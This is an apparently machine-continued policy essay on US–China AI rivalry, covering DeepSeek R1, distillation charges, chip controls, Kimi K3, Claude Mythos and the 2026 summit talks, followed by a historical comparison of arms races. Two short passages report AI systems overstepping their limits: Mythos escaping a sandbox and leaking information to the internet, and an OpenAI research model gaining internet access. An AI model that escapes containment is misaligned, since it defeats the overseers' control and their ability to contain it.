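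Two months later, on 22 April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to list offenders and would authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities of extracting American capabilities on an industrial scale. It named no company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that Trump was about to visit Beijing, where he hoped for economic concessions, which may explain the omission. In a cable described by TechRadar, the State Department did name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and asked diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

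On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: the first three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They listed the American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies judged the Chinese government was probably aware. This is better evidence than the American companies' claims alone because the agencies had no product to defend, but they did not publish the underlying records.

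China's commerce ministry had already rejected the charge when American officials made it against Moonshot that summer. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises the ministry's statement, which denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was widespread in both countries. If distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, Washington can protect its lead by guarding access to American models. Otherwise, it also has to worry about Chinese engineering.

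DeepSeek made distillation a political issue in 2025, but the White House did not issue its memorandum until fifteen months later. By then Anthropic had reported large-scale copying by two other companies, and the government might well have acted without R1.

### Did the controls fail?

R1 also started a debate about whether export controls on chips work. The Internet Governance Project argued that they had backfired by making Chinese companies more competitive, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. Huang stood to gain from their removal, but the argument does not depend on his motives. A company short of chips has good reason to learn to use them efficiently, and V3's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slower connections between chips.

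Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET thought it was too early to judge the controls. He told Meyer that they had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have a larger effect, as American companies installed newer chips that Chinese companies could not buy. Robert Trager of Oxford University said DeepSeek had itself admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Both points are fair, since DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell for a year. R1 is therefore weak evidence of how well the stricter rules of October 2023 worked.

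Others concluded that money should be spent better. If a company with modest resources could come this close, small firms and universities might too, and the chief executive of one start-up told Meyer that Washington should invest in them. Trump's first remarks, about saving billions, suggested a similar view, though he had just announced Stargate. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, shared this view and also supported controls. He told the House science committee in April 2025 that the United States should keep its advantage in chips and give more public support to research.

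Within a year of Bresnick's remarks, the government had allowed sales of both the H20 and the H200, before the test he proposed was complete. Later Chinese progress could therefore reflect either the failure of the controls or their removal.

### Safety rules and talks

The administration had cancelled Biden's order before the DeepSeek shock, but Sacks used R1 to defend the decision afterwards. The administration also kept using the race argument against other safety rules. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian governments, apparently referring to DeepSeek among others. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about sixty countries, including China, supported.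 Nothing in the administration's earlier positions suggests that it would have signed without the DeepSeek shock.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tested DeepSeek that autumn, so competition with China gave it a new task after safety, its original one, had fallen out of favour.

Appeals to the race with China did not always succeed. In the summer of 2025 Cruz led an attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, warning that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, and California passed its own law on advanced AI in September. The lopsided Senate vote suggests that DeepSeek had not persuaded Congress that safety rules would make the United States lose the race.

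The new administration did not resume the stalled Geneva talks with China in 2025. Washington's lack of interest in safety agreements predated R1, so DeepSeek probably gave officials, at most, another reason not to resume the talks.

### Beijing's response

R1 was good news for China's leaders, and apparently unexpected. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a new confidence in Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier, Li Qiang, on the day his company released R1, and attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders four weeks later. Local governments hurried to put AI into public services. In March the government announced a state-backed fund that it expected to raise about 1 trillion yuan for advanced technology, and in August the State Council set a target of 70 percent use of AI tools and agents in key areas by 2027.

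Much of this also had earlier origins. The slogan "AI Plus", under which officials promoted AI throughout the economy, had appeared in the government's annual report in March 2024. R1 gave them a cheap domestic model to do it with. Singer and Sheehan think the response was unusual because confidence was high while the economy was weak. Slow growth made it harder for Beijing to tighten control as it usually would, so it continued to promote the industry while promising new AI laws.

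China also offered more international cooperation than the United States did. It signed the Paris declaration, and in July 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan, Li proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. The proposal suited China, which wanted influence over the rules, and committed it to little.

After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again, Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. The American concession did not ease the competition, because Beijing saw dependence on Nvidia as a danger in itself.

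### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

Washington had the same argument again after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding and tied with Sol in a broader ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot charged much less than its American rivals and promised to let anyone download the model. K3 was ahead of the leading American models in at least one kind of work, whereas R1 had caught up with one kind of American model.

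Sacks, who had left his post but still advised Trump, again blamed regulation. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus asked why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when China spent so much less. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took the model as more evidence of the limits of chip controls. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official instead credited the model to Moonshot's use of banned Nvidia chips and distillation of American models, but Huang disagreed. If the official was right, the controls had failed because they were poorly enforced,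 which is an argument for stricter ones.

The government reacted more harshly than in January 2025, when Trump had welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper methods. He now threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW. He did so partly because American companies had begun to rely on them. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) notes that many preferred them to more powerful but more expensive American models. A general ban would have hurt American customers, unlike the ban on government devices, which had harmed almost nobody. Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley mostly opposed a general ban.

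Some of the debate moved towards safety, which had hardly happened after R1. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published on the legal and policy site Just Security, proposed that Washington test every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and allow those that passed onto the market. Another article on the site, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, said K3 alarmed security officials partly because it lacked guardrails. By then Anthropic's Mythos model had shown what AI could do to software, so a cheap and capable model that anyone could download looked more like a shared danger than R1 had.

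Despite K3 and the September advisory, the two governments agreed later that month to hold their dialogue on superintelligence. Washington was arranging to discuss safety with the Chinese government while accusing Chinese companies of theft.

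## Policy documents and reporting: Claude Mythos and the US–China AI talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI in May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's R1 had led to no such talks, partly because it was a rival's advance and led to competition, whereas Mythos was a shared danger. But the two governments saw Mythos differently. Because an American company had built it, American officials feared that someone else would eventually have a similar model. For China, it was both a rival's advance and a threat to Chinese computers.

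The sources are mostly short official texts, interviews, news reports and Chinese commentary in translation. They are enough to date each step of the talks but give much less evidence of why either government took it.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Large programs contain flaws that their makers have not noticed, and someone who finds one can often use it to break into computers running the program until the maker issues a repair. Serious attacks of this kind used to take skilled people months to prepare. On 7 April Anthropic announced a model that could do much of the work alone. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free video software library. It also escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and leaked information to the open internet.

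Anthropic wrote that some of these abilities had emerged from general improvements to the model, without deliberate training. For governments this was probably the worst news in the announcement, because any Chinese or American company that kept improving its general models might produce the same abilities without trying.

A model that finds flaws is equally useful for attacking systems and for repairing them. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave a limited version to eleven American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their own systems first. Anthropic offered $100 million of free use, after which it would charge. Defenders had only until someone else built an equal model to fix their systems, and organisations outside the project had to wait for others to publish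 repairs.

### Reactions in China

Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic does not officially offer it in China and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls. Programmers there use it anyway. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated a range of responses from the days after the announcement and found that few writers doubted Anthropic's claims.

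A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the technology outlet X.PIN that Mythos had not yet put ordinary people's payment accounts at risk, but that it lowered the skill an attacker needed. Serious attacks had required an expert, and an amateur might soon be able to carry one out by instructing an AI. Wen'an thought Anthropic was right to let large companies check their systems first.

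Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were angrier about who those companies were. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run a lot of open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn of the flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese firms had to search for them on their own. This complaint is strongest before a fix is public. Once the maintainers publish one, anyone in China can install it, although attackers can also study it to find the flaw. Chinese firms were worse off with software made in China, because Glasswing's members had little reason to examine it.

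Others saw a commercial motive. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, joked that selling access to a model made money but that "collecting protection money makes money too". It argued more seriously that Chinese companies might not catch up if American companies stopped selling their best models, because they could no longer distil those models or study how they solved problems. The technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart saw the price of Mythos, well above that of Anthropic's other models, as a sign that the most capable AI might become more expensive.

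By June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, had publicly told Elon Musk that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year.

Interest in rules came from senior officials. That month Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister at China's economic planning agency, told reporters that China would strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on overseeing AI. On 7 July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Ten days later Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes him as calling for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that "always remains under human control". These remarks do not mention Mythos by name. Chinese officials had used similar language since the 2017 plan, but senior officials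 were now using it more often.

The April reactions are a biased sample because one newsletter chose them and most of the writers work in technology. They show fairly well what informed Chinese readers were told, but they are weak evidence of what the leadership thought.

### Checks and the lead in Washington

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing safety requirements for AI companies and cited DeepSeek to defend doing so. Mythos, a model built by an American company, led it to move toward regulation. ChinaTalk reports that the model's potential for cyberattacks drove the White House to create what it quotes as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for frontier models. "De facto" suggests that companies needed approval before release in practice, though no licensing law required it. When David Sacks blamed regulation for the success of Kimi K3 in July 2026, AI companies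 therefore faced more regulation than they had after DeepSeek released R1.

Some also cited the same model as a reason to stay ahead. Anthropic made this case in April, when it called for a "decisive lead", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still making it in November, when he said that American laboratories had to keep their advantage as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. People who accept this view can support talks, but will want the United States to be ahead when it negotiates. This view also made checks before release awkward for Washington, because every week of checking shortens the lead that the checks are meant to protect.

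### GLM-5.2 and the length of the lead

Z.ai gave an early indication of how long the lead would last when it released GLM-5.2 in June, two months after the Mythos announcement. Like R1, it was an open-weight model. That month Tang promised a Chinese equal to Mythos by the end of the year, which implies that even Z.ai did not think GLM-5.2 was one. If he was right about the date, Anthropic's lead in this ability would be about eight months, roughly the "six months to a year" that Founder Park's joke had attributed to Amodei. Tang was promoting his company, but ChinaTalk's writers thought he might be off by only a few months, and Kimi K3 strengthened that impression in July.

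The release of GLM-5.2 revealed more about Beijing's approach. ChinaTalk found no sign that officials had looked closely at the model before its release, or that they routinely checked whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Kimi K3 was released in much the same way. By midsummer, the US government was checking models despite having cancelled its safety rules, while China, which talked more about controlling risk, seemed to be letting companies publish theirs without such checks.

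Observers doubted this would last. Three of ChinaTalk's writers thought that when a Chinese laboratory matched Mythos, the most likely outcome, or one tied for most likely, was a staged release in which ministries and large companies got the model first. They put the chance at between 45 and 65 percent. Another thought Beijing might keep such a model secret. These were informed guesses, made before the September summit.

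An open-weight release matters more for hacking than for most other abilities. Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it ran the model on its own computers. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the first open-weight model to match Mythos would end Glasswing's head start everywhere at once, including in China.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold official talks on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that the spokesman was confirming an earlier announcement by Bessent. Fudan University's commentary *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition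 and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published on 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended ways to avoid a repeat of the stalled Geneva talks of 2024. They proposed a modest exchange of technical practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, excluding export controls and open-source policy, with real experts in both delegations. TVB News' *Trump says President Xi is expected to visit US on September 24* (2026) reported that on 23 July Trump confirmed the visit and hinted that AI would feature prominently.

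American and Chinese officials discussed AI at economic and trade consultations on the weekend before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the Americans proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

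Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The leaders established the dialogue and agreed to set up the channel, and their armed forces agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

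American officials began to limit the agreement almost immediately. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that, days earlier, a Chinese spokesperson had said Beijing was still willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue.

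Trump's refusal did not cancel the dialogue, but it suggests that he distinguished between exchanging views with China, which he had accepted, and joint safety work, which he had not. By late October, officials were again discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. About a week earlier, Phoenix (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that Bessent hoped the two countries would build a channel for notifying each other of risks and would compare how they test large models. The channel that the leaders had agreed on in September therefore did not yet exist. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced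 chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated his July phrase about human control. It attributes no remark on AI to Trump and does not mention military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions".

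BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails", a looser phrase that neither Xinhua nor Bessent used. Bessent is the main source for the military pledge, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither government had explained how it would work. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge Bessent described covers all major military action, so it is much broader and harder to check.

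### Two versions of one agreement

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the September summit: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House account at length.

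| | White House | Xinhua |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House was therefore not announcing talks about what researchers call "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. But the disagreement over whether Xi had accepted Trump's term is a minor reason for caution about Shenzhen, where again only the American side reported one of the agreements.

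Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the talks on the weekend before the summit as an earlier one. The American deadline also allowed the Shenzhen meeting to count as the next exchange, which is how The Korea Times read it. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview describes a separate session of the dialogue with experts present. If there was none, the dialogue has so far consisted of finance officials and heads of state discussing AI among other topics.

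Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A stolen model, a hacked power grid and a laboratory model that escapes its controls are very different events, and a government might be willing to warn a rival about one but determined to hide another.

### What brought about the talks

The best evidence that Mythos helped bring about the AI talks comes from comparing two summits. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. Trade topped the agenda both times, but they agreed to an AI dialogue only in Beijing. Mythos appeared between the two meetings, and by the second the White House was treating dangerous models as its own problem. A government that feared accidents and cyberattacks would also want a channel for incidents, which would do little to slow a competitor. But other things changed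 between the meetings too, including overall US–China relations and the quality of Chinese models. None of the published texts mentions Mythos, and showing that it influenced Trump or Xi would take the sort of record that Goodpaster kept for Eisenhower.

The breach at OpenAI cannot explain the decision to talk, because it came four months later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a research model gained limited internet access, after which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause began on the weekend when American officials were proposing an alert system to the Chinese. The proposal may have been ready long before, and it is unclear whether Bessent knew of the breach when he made it. Axios had already reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Xiao Qian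 of Tsinghua University cited the growing number of incidents with frontier systems as a reason for the talks to move quickly, in a *Foreign Policy* essay that the university republished on 3 September. The incidents probably helped make an alert system look sensible, but they had no part in starting the dialogue.

The AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations, which explains why the treasury secretary led for the United States. His officials raised AI during consultations on tariffs, and the summit that created the AI dialogue also extended the trade truce and arranged lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. There is no evidence that either side made trade concessions to get the dialogue. The chip restrictions of November suggest that neither did, because Washington tightened them days before Shenzhen and the leaders still discussed AI.

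The two governments may also have wanted something to announce. Summits need results, and an agreement to exchange views requires little of either side. Xinhua included the AI dialogue in its list of "deliverables", just above the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The undefined incidents and Trump's remarks a week later both fit this explanation. The timing does too, because Trump accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing in November 2025, months before Mythos, so the summit would have needed results anyway.

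Chinese commentators argued that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). This explanation flatters China, and it does not fit the dates, since the leaders had already agreed on a dialogue in May.

Mythos most likely added AI to the agenda of a meeting the leaders would have held anyway. Without it, they would still have extended the truce and might have added a sentence about AI, which China had long wanted, but an official channel for incidents seems much less likely. A Treasury memorandum from before April proposing such a channel would weaken this judgment considerably.

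### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 another set of AI discoveries gave both governments reason to worry. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from an unreleased Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods that rely on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because it should withstand future quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the computation needed grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than designers of encryption want.

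The first official responses were calm. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the two American lattice-based standards. It expected the attack to improve but still advised governments to keep switching to the new methods. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

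Officials were more worried about unpublished discoveries. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that these concern cryptography now in use, and that they led American officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

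A flaw in widely used encryption endangers Chinese banks as well as American ones, which is a clear reason to warn Beijing. But part of the NSA's job is to read other countries' messages, and China might learn from a warning which of its own systems to repair first. Washington at first treated the findings as secrets. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

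## Case comparison: why some technology shocks led to races and others to negotiation

Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI after Mythos but not after DeepSeek released R1. Comparing only these two events cannot show why, because they differed in many ways, including which country built the model and the state of the trade negotiations. Political scientists handle this problem by adding a few cases that ended differently. They describe each case by the same short list of conditions and look for one that was present in the races and absent where rivals negotiated.

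### The method and its weaknesses

It is easier to disprove a claim with this kind of comparison than to prove one. One case in which rivals raced even though they could easily count each other's weapons would be enough to show that countable weapons do not guarantee an agreement. Finding out what does cause agreement is much harder. Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and nine cases cover at most nine of those, so several explanations will usually fit the same facts.

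The cases also depend on one another. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 pushed the United States towards the hydrogen bomb, which produced the fallout of 1954, and Lewis Strauss argued for more weapons both times. The United States was a party to seven of the nine cases. All nine are famous, so the share that led to races can't be used to estimate how often technology shocks in general do. Anyone who fills in a table of conditions already knows how each case ended and will be tempted to find a condition that fits.

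Comparisons are more reliable when the rivals stay the same. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to one in 1972, so something that changed in those eight years must explain the difference.

### Two shocks that led to racing

Germany answered HMS *Dreadnought* with battleships of the same kind, and by the winter of 1908–09 the British Admiralty suspected, with reason, that it was building them faster than its published programme. Tirpitz had promised contracts for two ships before the German parliament voted the money, and the arms company Krupp had enlarged its workshops for gun mountings, which took a long time to make. In March 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the House of Commons that Germany might have seventeen of the new ships by the spring of 1912. It had nine in service by then. The Admiralty wanted to order six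 ships in 1909, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four would do. The Conservative opposition campaigned on the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered eight.

Some of the pressure came from people who stood to gain from building the ships. Herbert Mulliner, who ran a company that made naval gun mountings and was short of orders, had been sending the Admiralty warnings about Krupp since 1906. He was right about the workshops, but the secret ships did not exist. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, suggested that Britain and Germany let each other's naval attachés see ships under construction, which would have easily settled the argument. The two governments spent more than two years discussing an exchange of information but never reached an agreement.

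The second case began on 3 September 1949, when an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested five days earlier. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first test. The United States had well over a hundred bombs and was still far ahead, but within weeks Strauss, then one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, was urging it to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect another country's test.

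The commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme. President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead, after a meeting that reportedly lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb and was told they could. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later. The Soviet programme dated from 1948, before Truman's decision. Washington never offered to hold back, but Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading Soviet physicists on the programme, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and he may have been right.

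### Two shocks that helped start talks

The designers of Castle Bravo expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had misjudged how one of the bomb's ingredients would behave. A month later, in April 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. By the summer of 1955 more than thirty million Japanese had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower had his advisers study a moratorium in the spring of 1954, but Strauss and the Pentagon opposed it, and in June John Foster Dulles reported that it would not be to America's advantage. The Soviet Union included a test ban in its disarmament proposals in May 1955. All three nuclear powers nevertheless kept testing until the moratorium of 1958.

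The Partial Test Ban Treaty took nine years to reach. Negotiators disagreed mainly about underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963 Moscow would accept three inspections a year on its territory, but Washington wanted seven. That August the two sides dropped the question and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's without inspectors. Both then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty, all underground. Fallout had put a ban on the agenda and kept it there, but fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to get the treaty signed. Moving the tests underground also removed most of the fallout, which greatly reduced the public pressure for a complete ban.

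The fourth case barely counts as a shock, since American intelligence had watched it develop for years. In November 1966 Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. A country that could shield its cities might be less afraid to strike first. The United States chose to overwhelm the shield with MIRVs, multiple warheads that let one missile hit several targets. McNamara believed that an attacker could always add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. He persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to propose talks in January 1967 before paying for an American shield. When Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that June, Kosygin replied that defences saved lives and that the two sides should limit offensive weapons instead.

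The talks, known as SALT, were due to begin in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting each to two anti-missile sites of 100 interceptors, and a separate agreement that froze the number of their missile launchers for five years. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the treaty as its main example of a deal that served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, which helps explain why officials who disagreed about arms control could all support it.

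SALT I left a large gap by not limiting warheads. In the spring of 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on MIRVs that included inspections, which they expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviets, who had not yet tested a MIRV, proposed a ban on making and deploying them that left testing free. Neither side accepted the other's offer. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June, while the talks in Vienna were still under way. The American stock of long-range nuclear warheads grew from about 4,000 in 1970 to more than 9,000 ten years later.

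### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that atomic weapons were a danger to everyone, but they also gave the Soviet Union a reason to catch up with the United States. The shared danger led to ambitious proposals for cooperation. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would have the right to inspect, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

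The Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan by proposing that countries first ban and destroy atomic bombs and settle the controls afterwards. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and two weeks after Baruch's speech the United States began atomic tests in the Pacific. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

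Hatz summarises two recent explanations of the failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring in American politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a RAND study that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps supports this second explanation, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States would also have kept the knowledge to make more, whatever happened to its existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that the bomb made radical ideas respectable from 1944 to 1951. Governments missed that chance, which a less alarming weapon might not have created.

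### The nine cases side by side

In the table, "both" means that people at the time saw a rival's advance and a shared danger in the same event.

| Shock | Rival's advance or shared danger | Who was behind | Quick counter-move? | Could compliance be checked? | Channel for talks? | Who at home gained from alarm | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Dreadnought*, 1906, and the scare of 1909 | Rival's advance | Germany, though Britain feared being overtaken | Yes, more ships | Mostly; ships were visible, their pace less so | Yes | Opposition, navy lobby, arms firms | Race; later talks failed |
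| Atomic bomb, 1945–46 | Both | Soviet Union | No, it took four years | Only with inspectors | Yes, the UN | Opponents of sharing secrets | Proposals, then a race |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Rival's advance | Soviet Union still, but catching up | Yes, the hydrogen bomb | Tests yes, laboratories no | No, UN talks had lapsed | Some weapons scientists, Air Force | Race |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Both | Soviet Union | Yes, more tests | Above ground yes, underground no | Yes, a UN subcommittee | Campaigners for a ban | More tests, a pause in 1958, a treaty in 1963 |
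| Sputnik, 1957 | Rival's advance | United States, in satellites | Yes, Explorer within four months | Satellites yes, missiles not yet | Broken off, then reopened | Democrats, armed services, scientists | Build-up and talks |
| Anti-missile defences and MIRVs, 1966–72 | Both | United States in defences, Soviet Union in MIRVs | Yes, more warheads | Launchers yes, warheads no | Yes, from 1967 | Armed services, contractors | Limits on defences and launchers; warheads grew |
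| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Rival's advance | China | Yes, funds and plans | No | Yes, but not for AI | AI scientists, science ministry | Faster national programme |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Rival's advance | China, but closing the gap | Partly, bans and chip controls | No | Stalled since 2024 | AI companies, critics of China | Competition, no talks that year |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Both | China | Partly, within months | No | Yes, trade talks and summits | Supporters of checks and of a US lead | Dialogue, with competition continuing |

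The type of shock fits the outcomes best. All five events that people saw mainly as a rival's advance led to more effort or continued competition, while all four that also alarmed them about a shared danger led to proposals or talks. But Sputnik, which did not itself endanger both sides, also helped the test-ban talks by changing who advised Eisenhower, and the atomic bomb caused widespread fear but produced no agreement. A shared danger seems to lead governments to negotiate more reliably than it leads them to agree. The classification is also debatable, since America's military chiefs saw Moscow's interceptors simply as a Soviet advance.

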